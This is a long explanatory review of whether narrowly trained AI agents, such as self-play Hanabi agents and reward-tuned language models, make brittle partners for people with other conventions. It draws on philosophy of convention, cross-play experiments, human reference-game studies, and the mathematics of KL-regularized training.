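# Do narrowly aligned AI agents make brittle partners for people with different conventions?

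## Conventions, unfamiliar partners and narrow alignment

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions, such as playing a card or answering a message, to pursue a goal. How well an agent works with people depends largely on conventions, which are shared habits, such as driving on the right, that work because everyone follows the same one. People learn many conventions and switch between them depending on who they are with. But developers often train an agent to behave in one way, and researchers disagree about how well such an agent works with people whose habits differ from the ones it learned.

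### What counts as a convention

The standard philosophical account of convention comes from David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). Lewis starts from coordination problems, in which people want roughly the same outcome, can reach it in at least two ways, and must each choose according to what they expect the others to do. In one of his examples, the telephone system in Oberlin, Ohio, cut off every local call after three minutes for about a decade. If both people called back, they got a busy signal, and if both waited, they stayed disconnected. Residents settled into a habit where the original caller called back and the other person waited. Having the older person call back would have worked almost as well, as long as everyone did the same.

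Lewis first defined a convention as a regularity in a recurring coordination problem that everyone follows, expects the others to follow, and prefers to follow if the others do. A later version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out in five clauses, adds that a different regularity would have worked if people had followed it instead. It also requires common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows these conditions hold, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

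Philosophers have attacked nearly every part of the definition, and the common-knowledge condition is especially hard to apply to software, since a card-playing program may represent nothing about what its partner knows. A weaker definition is enough for studying programs, in which a convention is a regularity that solves a coordination problem, that each party follows because the others do, and that could have been different. For a program, "because the others do" means that the habit earned reward in training only because the partner shared it. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) consider only results, treating a convention as a set of strategies that score well when paired with one another.

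Lewis contrasts coordination problems with situations in which people have dominant choices, meaning actions they prefer no matter what others do. A driver has reason to keep the brakes in repair in both Britain and the United States, but reason to keep left only in Britain. This distinction helps in diagnosing failures, because bad brakes are dangerous everywhere, while someone who keeps left on an American road may be an excellent driver who learned in another country. The boundary is not always sharp, and some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treat a convention's arbitrariness as a matter of degree.

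When people have no habit to follow yet, they often converge on an option that stands out to both of them, which the economist Schelling (1980) called a focal point. When Schelling asked people to name heads or tails and try to match an unseen partner, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails.

### A game with two conventions

In a simple game, two players each choose A or B without talking, and they score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A developer could train an agent for this game by self-play, in which the agent plays with copies of itself and training strengthens whatever earns reward. If the agent and its copy each choose A with probability p, they match with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is lowest, at 0.5, when p = 0.5, and highest, at 1, when p is 0 or 1. Training therefore pushes the agent towards always choosing A or always choosing B. Which one it learns depends on accidents, such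 as the random numbers at the start of the run.

Suppose a second developer trains another agent in the same way. Each agent scores 1 with its own copy. When the two agents meet, they match only if both training runs ended on the same letter, which has probability 0.5. Each pair therefore scores either 1 or 0, and the average over many pairs is 0.5. This test, in which an agent plays with partners from separate training runs, is called cross-play. The gap between the self-play and cross-play scores, here 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, measures how brittle the agents are. The gap grows with the number of options. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a version with ten identical levers, where strangers can expect an average score of only 0.1.

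A brittle partner is an agent that scores well with the partners it was trained for and much worse with competent partners who follow other conventions. The definition needs both conditions. An agent that tosses a coin every round scores 0.5 with everybody, so its scores show no gap between partners, but it is a poor partner for all of them.

A high cross-play score does not guarantee that agents will coordinate well with people. Suppose a training method favours A, so that nine runs in ten settle on it. Two agents from separate runs match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but people who all use B would match a randomly chosen agent only one time in ten. Hu and colleagues accordingly describe cross-play among agents of one method as an easy-to-run proxy for play with humans. People also share a sense of which option stands out, which a program trained from scratch lacks. Two people drawn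 at random from Schelling's sample would match about three times in four, because "heads" already stood out to most of them.

### Two ways of meeting a stranger

In zero-shot coordination, an agent must cooperate with an independently trained partner the first time they meet, with no prior agreement beyond a general learning rule. Hu and colleagues give the example of several firms whose self-driving cars will meet in unfamiliar traffic. The firms could agree on a method for training the cars, but not on the particular strategies it produces. Each car may therefore rely on the others having been built to work with unfamiliar partners.

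Ad hoc teamwork drops that assumption, so the teammates may be human or may have been trained in any way. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), compare it to a pick-up soccer game abroad, where a good player who doesn't speak the others' language watches them to work out which position to fill. In their proposed test, the experimenter takes a team that already reaches some minimum score, replaces a random member with the candidate agent and records how the team does. The candidate with the higher total over many tasks and teams is the better teammate. A potential teammate counts as competent if it belongs to at least one team that reaches the minimum, so that an agent isn't scored low for having partners nobody could work with.

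Strictly speaking, a human partner belongs under ad hoc teamwork, since no learning rule produced the person's habits. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) classify human partners this way in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, although humans are often the intended partners in papers on zero-shot coordination.

Another difference is that the pure zero-shot setting doesn't let an agent update its strategy after training, while work on ad hoc teamwork usually lets it learn about its teammates. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), for instance, proposes showing an agent ten games played by its new teammates before it plays one with them. A few rounds of experience can raise scores a great deal. The table gives expected scores when the A-or-B game runs for ten rounds and both players see each result. The stranger in the last column always plays the same letter, which is equally likely to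 be A or B.

| Agent's rule | With its own copy | With the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Always plays the letter it learned in training | 10 | 5 |
| Chooses at random every round | 5 | 5 |
| Starts at random, then copies the partner's last choice | 5 | 9.5 |
| Starts at random, repeats after a match, chooses at random after a mismatch | 9 | 9 |

The copying agent does very well with a stranger who sticks to one letter, but badly with another copier. If two copiers start on different letters, each keeps switching to the other's last letter, so they never match. Stone and colleagues similarly warn that even simple games become intricate when the teammate may also adapt. The agent in the bottom row avoids this problem but scores one point less in self-play than the rigid agent. Sriraman and colleagues note more generally that an agent trained for many partners may score lower with a given partner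 than a specialist would, because it has to find out whom it is playing with.

### Hanabi and Overcooked

Most of the experiments with game-playing agents use one of two games. The first, Hanabi, is a cooperative card game in which two to five players try to build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from one to five. A perfect game scores 25, though some shuffles of the deck make that impossible. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint. A hint points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank, and the supply of hints is limited. Three misplayed cards end the game. Dizdarević and colleagues score such a game as 0, whereas Hu and colleagues, in their test with human players, let the team keep its points, so the two papers' averages are not directly comparable.

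Because hints are scarce, players use conventions to give them meanings beyond the literal one. Hu and colleagues found an agent that hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as a cue to play the second. They trained twelve agents with one self-play method, varying the random seed and the network design. The agents averaged 23.97 with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with each other. How far scores fall depends on how much the runs differ. Another self-play agent in the same paper scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the seed.

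Overcooked is a commercial video game about a kitchen, and researchers use a simplified version with two cooks on a small grid. The cooks put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. In the common version, each soup earns the team 20 points, and the pair delivers as many as it can before time runs out. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so the difficulty is in moving around each other and dividing the work. They cannot stand on the same square, and in a ring-shaped kitchen they block each other unless they walk in the same direction around the ring. Who fetches onions and who fetches dishes is often a convention as well.

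### Narrow alignment in games and in language models

A narrowly aligned agent is one trained or tuned to behave in one way, whatever conventions its partner follows. One example is an agent trained in Hanabi by self-play, because its training rewards only success with copies of itself. Another is a language model whose post-training was one-sided, for example because it favoured one style of answering or one set of values. Post-training is the tuning with examples, human preferences or rewards that follows a model's initial training on text.

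A game agent that starts from random play has no other conventions to forget, whereas a language model has already learned from text by people with many different habits, so researchers can compare what it can do before and after post-training. Values also differ from conventions in Lewis's sense. People drive on a particular side of the road because others do, but those who value individual autonomy do not usually do so merely because their neighbours do. Experiments on values are therefore evidence about conventions by analogy. They can show what happens to the other options when training rewards only one.

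In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) distinguish a language model's default behaviour from its steerability. Default behaviour is what the model does when nothing in the prompt indicates which perspective or convention to follow. Steerability is how reliably it adopts another perspective when told to. In their example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with animal products by default, but should suggest a vegan one if it learns that the user is vegan. They measure the default by giving the model an everyday dilemma without guidance. Each of the two possible actions matches one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism versus collectivism. They measure steerability by adding a description of one side and an instruction to answer accordingly, then repeating the test for the other side. In the multiple-choice version, a question counts as steerable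 only if the model follows both instructions.

Neither property implies the other. A model that opens with A in every game but changes to B on request has a narrow default, yet it scores 1 with any partner who states a convention beforehand. Loss of steerability is therefore much closer to brittleness than a narrow default is. Even a fully steerable model may fail with people who never state their conventions, and some people could not state them if asked. Lewis discusses two rowers who fall into a common rhythm that they would find very hard to describe. Players also develop shorthand during reference games, experiments in which one person describes an item and another must pick it out. A partner in these situations has to infer the convention from behaviour.

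### The question and four answers

Does an agent trained towards one way of behaving lose the ability to cooperate with people whose conventions differ from the ones it learned?

- Some researchers expect that it does, because training that rewards a single convention gives the agent no practice in recognising or following any other.
- A rival view is that an agent can manage with one policy provided that the policy avoids arbitrary conventions, which is the aim of the other-play method of Hu and colleagues.
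- Others would train agents on records of human behaviour or with many different partners, so that the agents meet a range of conventions before they meet people.
- There is also a case for keeping the agent steady and leaving the adjustment to people, who can learn to predict a partner that behaves the same way every time.

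## How people form and adapt conventions with each other

Two strangers can build a working convention in a few minutes, and each can set it aside when talking to someone else. Psychologists study both skills with repeated reference games, in which partners refer to the same items over many rounds. The results show how a competent human partner behaves, which gives a standard for judging AI agents.

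### Naming the same figures again and again

Many researchers use a version of the game in *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986). In the original, eight pairs of Stanford students played. Partners sat on either side of an opaque screen with identical sets of twelve cards, each showing a tangram, an abstract black figure made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put theirs in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair played six rounds, with a new order each time, in about 25 minutes.

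In the first round, one director said that a figure looked like "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round, the description had shortened to "the ice skater". Directors averaged 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, with the steepest drop between the first two rounds. The director's speaking turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. Pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures, so the short descriptions worked.

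Matchers helped shape the descriptions. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs treat each description as a proposal that the listener accepts or asks the speaker to improve. In one exchange the director said "the rabbit", the matcher answered with a drawn-out "uh", and the director added that the rabbit was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down. Matchers asked for more detail on 36% of the figures in the first round and 3% in the last. Exchanges in which the director offered one phrase and the matcher accepted it rose from 18% to 84%.

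The short names fit the definition of a convention, since another pair could have chosen different names and done equally well. Pairs also kept using their names when a vaguer description would have been enough. Fewer figures are left as a round goes on, so the next one takes less description to pick out. Directors took advantage of this in the first round, using 4.6 fewer words with each position, but in the sixth round they used only 0.4 fewer. Part of the difference may be that an eight-word description leaves little to cut. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also point out that by the sixth round the pair had a preferred name for each figure and used it wherever in the order the figure came up.

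People seem to shorten a description once they have evidence that their current listener understands it. Practice at describing things doesn't explain the shortening. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) discusses an experiment by Hupet and Chantraine in which people repeatedly described the same items for an imagined partner who would see the descriptions later. Those descriptions did not get shorter, and some got longer. In older work by Krauss and Weinheimer, speakers kept using long descriptions when they learned that the listener was making repeated errors.

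Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, separated the effects of practice at the task from those of conventions within a single game. Their 151 pairs played five blocks of rounds with ten tangrams. Five tangrams were targets in every block, while the other five were targets only once each, at different points in the game. Players became faster, briefer and more accurate mainly on the tangrams they had discussed before. Practice alone should have helped them just as much with tangrams that first came up late in the game.

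### What changes when the partner changes

In 1996 the psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark introduced the term "conceptual pact" for a temporary agreement between speakers about how to think of an object. In one of their experiments, which Hawkins and colleagues describe, speakers could call an object "the shoe" because it was the only shoe in view. When other shoes appeared, they switched to a more specific name, such as "the pennyloafer". Many speakers kept using the specific name once the other shoes were gone, even though "the shoe" would have been enough.

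Listeners seem to associate a pact with the speaker they made it with, rather than simply linking a word to an object in memory. In *When conceptual pacts are broken*, Metzing and Brennan (2003) had a listener and a speaker settle on expressions for a set of objects. Either the original speaker or a new one then referred to the same objects, sometimes with a new expression. Listeners were slower to look at the right object when a new expression came from the original speaker than when it came from the new one. For example, if a friend who had always said "the ice skater" suddenly said "the dancer", the listener might pause to wonder whether the friend meant a different figure. A new speaker's choice of words did not seem to cause this interference.

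Listeners therefore remember both a name and who agreed to it, and they expect a familiar partner to keep using it unless the partner means something else. Psychologists disagree about how quickly this knowledge affects understanding. In some experiments, people apparently failed to take their partner into account when they first heard a phrase. *Partner-specific adaptation in dialog*, a later review with new analyses of Metzing and Brennan's data, concludes that this knowledge can affect understanding early.

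Speakers also adjust to a change of partner. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) had directors play six rounds of the tangram game with one matcher, then six more with a second matcher, using the same figures. The researchers varied what the second matcher had seen and heard of the first conversation. Each condition had eight groups of three students.

| Second matcher during the first conversation | Words per figure, last round with first matcher | Words per figure, first round with second matcher | Seconds for that round |
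|---|---|---|---|
| Sat beside the director as a silent participant | 8.8 | 15.4 | 70 |
| Watched and listened by video from the next room | 11.3 | 22.6 | 128 |
| Sat in the room and listened, but could not see the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 | 217 |
| Was elsewhere, doing something else | 8.2 | 30.4 | 196 |

Directors went back to long descriptions with a new matcher who knew nothing of the first conversation, but kept most of their shorthand with one who had sat silently beside them throughout it. They took longer with matchers who had watched the conversation on video than with the silent participants, though both had the same information. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark suggest that speakers are more confident about what they share with someone who took part in a conversation than with someone who only observed it. The video watchers came from a different university than the other students, but all the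 groups did about equally well with their first matchers.

People recover quickly from a change of partner. In the groups where the second matcher had been elsewhere while the director worked with the first, the new pair took 196 seconds for its first round, then 116, 78 and 45. By the fourth round, the new pair was as fast as the director and first matcher had been (48 seconds).

### Expectations about a partner and about everyone else

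To account for these findings, Hawkins and colleagues propose that people combine habits they use with everyone and habits specific to each partner. If people had only partner-specific habits, a community could never arrive at shared words, and if they had only general ones, they would not go back to long descriptions with a stranger. The proposal takes the form of a hierarchical Bayesian model. A Bayesian model represents beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives, and this one is hierarchical because it has two levels, one for the community and one for each partner.

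At the upper level, a person has expectations about what words mean across the community, which Hawkins and colleagues write as Θ. These include how widely people share each meaning. A doctor can expect almost any patient to know the word "dog", but should be less sure about "sclerotic aorta". At the lower level, the person has expectations about the meanings that a particular partner uses, written φₖ for partner k. With a stranger, these come entirely from the community level. What the partner then says and does is the data, Dₖ, and the person revises both levels by the following rule:

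P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) × P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Θ)

The left side is the person's new belief about the partner and the community together, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is how likely the partner's behaviour would be if the partner used the meanings φₖ. The second is how likely a member of the community would be to use those meanings, and the third is what the person believed about the community beforehand. The person predicts this partner by averaging over the possible communities, and learns about the community by averaging over what each partner might mean.

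A small invented example shows why the two levels change at different speeds. Suppose that everyone in a community usually calls a certain tangram either "the skater" or "the dancer", and that each person uses their usual word nine times in ten. A newcomer has no idea which word is more common. When the first partner says "skater", the probability that this is the partner's usual word rises from 0.5 to

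(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

After the partner has said "skater" three times in a row, the probability that this partner prefers the word is 0.999. The newcomer's expectation about the next stranger changes much less, because all this evidence concerns one person. Suppose the newcomer starts out as uncertain about the community as if they had already met four people, two who preferred each word. If the newcomer then meets n partners who clearly prefer "skater", the probability that the next stranger prefers it is (2 + n) / (4 + n). One such partner raises it from 0.5 to 0.6, and it stays there however often that partner repeats the word. Three such partners raise it to 0.71.

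The table compares this partial-pooling learner with the two simpler kinds that Hawkins and colleagues consider. A no-pooling learner keeps a separate model of every partner and learns nothing about the community. A complete-pooling learner has one model for everyone. The partial-pooling learner has a model of each partner and a model of the community.

| What the newcomer has heard | Current partner prefers "skater" (partial pooling) | Next stranger, no pooling | Next stranger, partial pooling | Next stranger, complete pooling |
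|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "Skater" once from one partner | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| "Skater" three times from one partner | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.999 |
| "Skater" three times from each of three partners | over 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.71 | over 0.999 |

A complete-pooling learner has one set of meanings for everyone, so it would use a private name from its first partner with a stranger and expect the stranger to understand it. A Hanabi agent that stops learning after self-play has the same problem and also cannot revise its meanings.

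The model also explains why people start with long descriptions. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' simulations, the speaker initially thinks that each of two words has a 55% chance of meaning the right object to the listener and a 45% chance of meaning the wrong one. Using one word would therefore mislead the listener 45% of the time, while using both would do so only about 20% of the time (0.45²). About half the time, the two words would contradict each other and the listener would learn nothing, but in the model, this is much less harmful than a false belief. The extra word is worth including until the speaker has seen the listener choose correctly a few times. The simulated speakers used about 1.5 words on average at the start and about 1 by the end.

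Hawkins and colleagues tested the model on 92 participants in 23 groups of four. Each participant played a tangram game by text chat with each of the other three members in turn, for 16 trials per partner. A coloured icon showed who the current partner was, and the two players swapped roles throughout. Descriptions got shorter over the trials with each partner and longer again when the partner changed. But the first description for each new partner was shorter than the first for the previous one. In simulations across a wide range of settings, only the partial-pooling model consistently produced both the return to longer descriptions and the shorter first descriptions.

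The wording followed a similar pattern. Current partners used overlapping words throughout the game, and group members who were not currently paired used increasingly similar words as it went on. The complete-pooling model predicted that agreement within pairs would fall when people first changed partners, because they would keep using the names they had used with their first partner. In the simulation, agreement fell from 99% to 85%, but Hawkins and colleagues found no such drop among people.

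People's openings could get shorter through practice even if they learned nothing about their community. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge this. Their best evidence against this explanation is that different groups settled on different names, since practice would not lead the members of a group to use the same ones. The experiment supports the general pattern of learning more strongly than the exact equations, because other mechanisms, such as memories that include who was speaking, might produce the same pattern.

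### Extending a name to new things

People who have agreed on a convention for one item may also need to talk about items they haven't discussed. On one theory, a newly coined name is like a person's name and applies only to the item it was coined for. On another, two people who agree to see one figure as a walking man also come to see similar figures that way. Ji and colleagues designed their tangram game to test which theory is right. Before the game, each participant alone described 20 tangrams that did not appear in the game but each resembled one that did. After the game, participants described the same 20 for their partner, without feedback.

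Ji and colleagues used software to score how similar the partners' descriptions were in meaning, with a maximum score of 1. The partners' descriptions of lookalike figures were 0.03 more similar after the game than before. This small average rise could partly reflect the change of task, because the participants were now writing for someone they knew. A better test compares lookalikes of figures that the pair had named in every block with lookalikes of figures they had named once. The rise was only about 0.01 larger for the first group, with a 95% interval that reached zero, though Ji and colleagues put the probability of a real difference at 0.94.

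Players' descriptions after the game also resembled the ones they had used during it more closely when the two figures being described looked more alike. People tend to describe similar pictures in similar ways even without a convention, so this result alone is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger when combined with another analysis, in which agreement between partners also depended on how closely a figure resembled the ones they had named together. On balance, the experiment suggests that conventions extend to new items, but modestly and mostly to items that look much like the ones already named.

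### Three abilities to measure in an agent

The experiments suggest that a good partner starts with a sensible guess about a stranger, adapts quickly to that person, and carries only some of what it has learned over to the next person. Researchers can measure these three abilities separately.

Before a pair gets much feedback, their starting guess determines how well they do. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, ran a tangram game with pairs of people and pairs that included a language model. In the first block, matchers in the human pairs chose the correct figure from a grid of ten 81% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. By the last block, accuracy had risen to 93% and descriptions had shortened from 20 words to 6. In another experiment by Hawkins and colleagues, pairs had to communicate with made-up words such as "niwa" instead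 of a language they shared. On the first trial they chose correctly from four objects 19% of the time, no better than guessing, although most pairs eventually built a working vocabulary. The tasks differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that people owe much of their early success to words and resemblances they already share.

Researchers can measure updating by counting how many rounds a pair needs to approach its best performance. In Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's groups with an absent second matcher, the first pair took 304 seconds in round one, 131 in round two and 48 in round six. About two thirds of the total reduction in time came after just one round. An agent that needs thousands of games to learn a new partner's habits may eventually score as well as one that learns quickly, but few people would play with it for that long.

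Carry-over is harder to judge because both too little and too much cause problems. One measure is the share of the time saved with the first partner that remains after the switch to the second. In the same groups, the first round with the second matcher took 196 seconds, so the share was (304 − 196) / (304 − 48), or about 42%. The share was 94% when the second matcher had sat beside the director. People evidently carry over more when they have reason to think the new partner already knows the names. These percentages also include general skill at the game, so a careful test would record how often a speaker opens with an old name that the new partner cannot know.

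How much people should carry over from one partner to the next also depends on the community. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that people may generalise more readily if they believe their partners know one another than if they expect many newcomers. An agent that treats every user as a member of one close-knit group would therefore generalise too much from its first few conversations.

### Two private codes in one team

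A new partner may also arrive with a well-practised code of their own. Weber and Camerer (2003) studied this situation in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* as a small-scale model of company mergers. Pairs of students formed "firms" and were each given the same 16 photographs of offices. In each round, the manager described eight of them in a set order, and the employee had to pick them out. They swapped roles every round for 20 rounds and earned more money the faster they finished.

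Each two-person firm developed its own shorthand for the pictures. One pair began with a long description of three people looking at charts on two computers and ended up calling the picture "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". Another pair named a picture after a professor whose class both were taking. The average time to complete a round fell from 249 seconds to 48.

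Weber and Camerer then merged two firms. A member of one firm managed both their old partner and an employee from the other firm for ten more rounds. The average time rose from 48 seconds to 130, and all 11 merged firms slowed down. The average was 111 seconds over the first five rounds after the merger and 61 over the last five, still slower than the 52 seconds that the separate firms had averaged just before merging. Group size was probably not the cause, because in five control sessions, teams of three from the start learned as quickly as the pairs.

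The merged teams still did much better than beginners. By the same calculation as before, about 59% of the time saving remained after the merger. But the mismatch slowed the familiar employee as well as the newcomer. In the first round after the merger, the familiar employee took 114 seconds and the newcomer took 146. By the fourth round, both took about 80. A separate model of each partner helps less here, because the manager had to describe each picture to both employees at once, and the name that suited one meant nothing to the other.

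The participants underestimated how much the merger would slow them down. They could see both firms' completion times when they predicted the merged firm's average, and they could earn up to $10 for an accurate prediction. On average they predicted 69 seconds, but the actual average was 86. Of the 43 predictions, 33 were too optimistic.

They also tended to blame each other. On a nine-point scale of ability at the task, newcomers from the other firm rated their old partner 6.7 on average and their new manager 4.8. The familiar employees rated the manager 7.3 and the newcomer 6.2. Both the managers and the familiar employees recognised that the newcomer had the harder job, but on average they still rated the newcomer as less able. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on speed. There were only 11 sessions, the managers' own ratings of the two employees did not differ reliably, and people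 may think well of someone they have already succeeded with. Still, a random draw decided which firm took over the other, so there was no reason to expect the newcomers to be less able. People who rate an AI partner could make the same mistake and score a competent agent poorly because its conventions differ from theirs.

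## The case that training for one way of behaving makes brittle partners

Critics of self-play argue that it produces brittle partners. They reason that many tasks have several conventions that work equally well, and that an agent rewarded only for its score with copies of itself has no reason to keep more than one, or to learn to understand a partner who follows another. On this view, nobody notices the problem until the partner changes, because the agent's training score stays high. A similar argument applies to language models, though the narrowing there comes from how training weighs rewards against the model's original habits.

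### Why self-play settles on one convention

Hu and colleagues attribute the surplus of conventions to symmetries, which are ways to relabel a game without changing its rules or scores. Hanabi plays the same if its five colours swap names, and there are 120 ways to relabel them. A convention that gives each colour hint its own meaning therefore has up to 120 equally good versions. Conventions can also differ by more than their labels. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, one agent used colour hints to show that its partner could probably discard the fourth card, while another used different colours to point to different cards to play. Runs with such different conventions reached similar final scores.

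Self-play searches for the policy π that maximises J(π, π), its expected score when paired with itself. Scores with other partners are not in this formula, so they don't affect what the agent learns. In the ten-round version of the A-or-B game, an agent that always plays A scores 10 with its own copy, and so does one that starts with A and then copies its partner's last choice. With the stranger described earlier, who sticks to one letter, the first agent averages 5 and the second 9.5. Self-play doesn't favour the second agent, because a partner who plays B never appears in training.

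An agent can behave very poorly in situations it never met in training. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, trained chains of agents in which the first learned to play with a partner that moved at random, and each later agent learned to play with the already trained agent before it. The fifth agent averaged 22.77 points with the fourth agent from its own chain, but 17.04 with fourth agents from other chains. It lost all its points by misplaying cards in 0.4% of games with its own partner and in about 20% of games with partners from other chains, though the latter rate varied widely. In over 90% of these failures, the agent estimated that playing a card would gain points and that the safer moves would lose them. It failed because its estimates made no sense in positions it had not seen before, not because it knowingly gambled.

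Some evidence also suggests that agents trained with a single partner learn less about how to infer what a partner is like. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained Overcooked agents that could tell their partner whether to prepare ingredients or serve soup. Some agents always had the same partner, while others met partners who were faster at one job or the other. Agents trained with varied partners did better with new ones, and the researchers could work out a partner's speed more accurately from those agents' memory. In a harder version, the agents could not see their partners, who varied in how often they moved at random. Agents trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one.

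But variety alone was not enough. Agents that met the full range of partners but could not direct them stored even less about their partners' abilities than agents that had only one partner. An agent seems to learn about its partner when partners differ and the difference affects what it should do. Self-play removes the differences between partners. The partners in this experiment differed in skill, not in convention, so the result supports the argument only by analogy.

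The self-play score reveals almost nothing about these weaknesses. Hu and colleagues compared two groups of agents. The first scored 23.97 in self-play but 2.52 in cross-play. The second, which had also learned to predict which cards were playable, scored a nearly identical 24.09 in self-play but 17.65 in cross-play. Even cross-play can miss a weakness if all the agents come from one training method. Cui and colleagues tested agents trained by other-play, which averaged 24.14 with themselves and 21.77 with each other. These agents usually hinted ranks, and they averaged 4.05 with a partner that had learned to hint colours.

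### Early cross-play results in Hanabi

*The Hanabi Challenge*, which proposed the game as a test for AI research in 2019, gave the first large demonstration. For the two-player test, the researchers trained 50 agents independently with one learning method, kept the ten best, and added the best agent from a second method, Rainbow. Every pair then played 1,000 games. All eleven agents averaged at least 20 points with their own copies. Scores dropped sharply when two different agents played together, and some agents scored almost nothing with any partner except their own copies. The pattern was similar in four-player games, where one agent joined three copies of another.

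Programs with hand-written rules can be just as brittle. SmartBot, one of the best of these at two-player Hanabi, infers what its cards could be from its partner's moves, assuming that the partner follows SmartBot's own rules. If the partner does not, SmartBot may rule out every possible identity for one of its cards. When the researchers paired it with the learning agents, SmartBot crashed in every game, and simple repairs only led to scores of zero.

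Two features of the test made the results look worse than they might have. A team that misplayed three cards scored zero, and the researchers noted that this rule matters much more between strangers than in self-play. The agents also didn't use sample games by their new partners. The test therefore measured whether the agents' fixed habits happened to be compatible, and an agent that could learn from examples had no chance to show it.

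Separate training runs do not always end in different conventions, either. The Rainbow agents learned nearly the same strategy in every run, mostly hinting ranks to show that the partner's newest card was playable. The researchers suspected that this was partly because Rainbow's memory covered only the last move, which limited the strategies it could learn. Because the runs were so similar, they included only one Rainbow agent in the test.

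Self-play scores soon approached the maximum of 25. In 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues cited a method that averaged 24.61, but they still described play with unfamiliar partners, especially people, as an unsolved problem.

### How reward training narrows a language model

Post-training with rewards makes high-scoring answers more likely in a language model that has already learned many conventions. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximising reward alone makes a model's range of answers collapse. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the base model, the version before this training. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise.

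For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the base model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)].

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the base model. The number β is the inverse temperature, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. The best possible π turns out to be

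π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(β r(y)).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = (1/β)(log[π*(y) / π₀(y)] + log Z). Putting this into the first formula gives

J(π) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π*(y)].

The first term is the same whatever the model does. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π*, so J is highest when that divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π*.

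Now compare two answers, a and b, where a earns Δ more reward than b. Z cancels when one probability is divided by the other, leaving

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] × exp(βΔ).

Reward training therefore multiplies the base model's odds by exp(βΔ). Suppose a follows one convention and b follows another, the base model is equally likely to use either, Δ is 0.1 and β is 50. The odds become exp(5), or about 148 to 1, so the model uses the second convention in fewer than 1% of its answers. If the base model had used the second convention nine times as often as the first, the trained model would still use the first about 16 times as often as the second.

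Dierking and colleagues suggest that two equally good conventions can earn different rewards because a slight majority of the people whose preferences the reward reflects favors one of them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a common way to turn people's choices into rewards, a reward gap of 0.1 means that about 52.5% of people prefer the first answer. A nearly even split among people can therefore become a ratio of 148 to 1 in the model's answers. Dierking and colleagues also show that if every answer expressing one perspective earns at least Δ more than every answer expressing another, the odds of the first perspective over the second grow by at least a factor of exp(βΔ).

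GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, prove that the KL-regularized objective has a narrow optimum under common settings. "Mode collapse" is the loss of all but one cluster of good answers. With a weak penalty (a β of 1,000 in the notation used here), a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as an alternative that was equally likely before training. Even unlimited computing power and perfect training would not prevent this, because the narrow result is the optimum.

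They also prove that when two answers earn the same reward, the optimum keeps the base model's odds between them, however strong the KL penalty is. An answer that was rare before training therefore stays rare relative to an equally good common one. The optimum can still include several kinds of good answer if the penalty is strong enough, or if rewards and base probabilities balance each other, so the proofs do not show that every use of a KL penalty leads to collapse.

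*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that every answer the base model might give keeps a probability above zero. That probability could be as low as one in 10⁴³, in which case no user would ever see the answer. The proof is therefore compatible with the result above, although the two seem to conflict.

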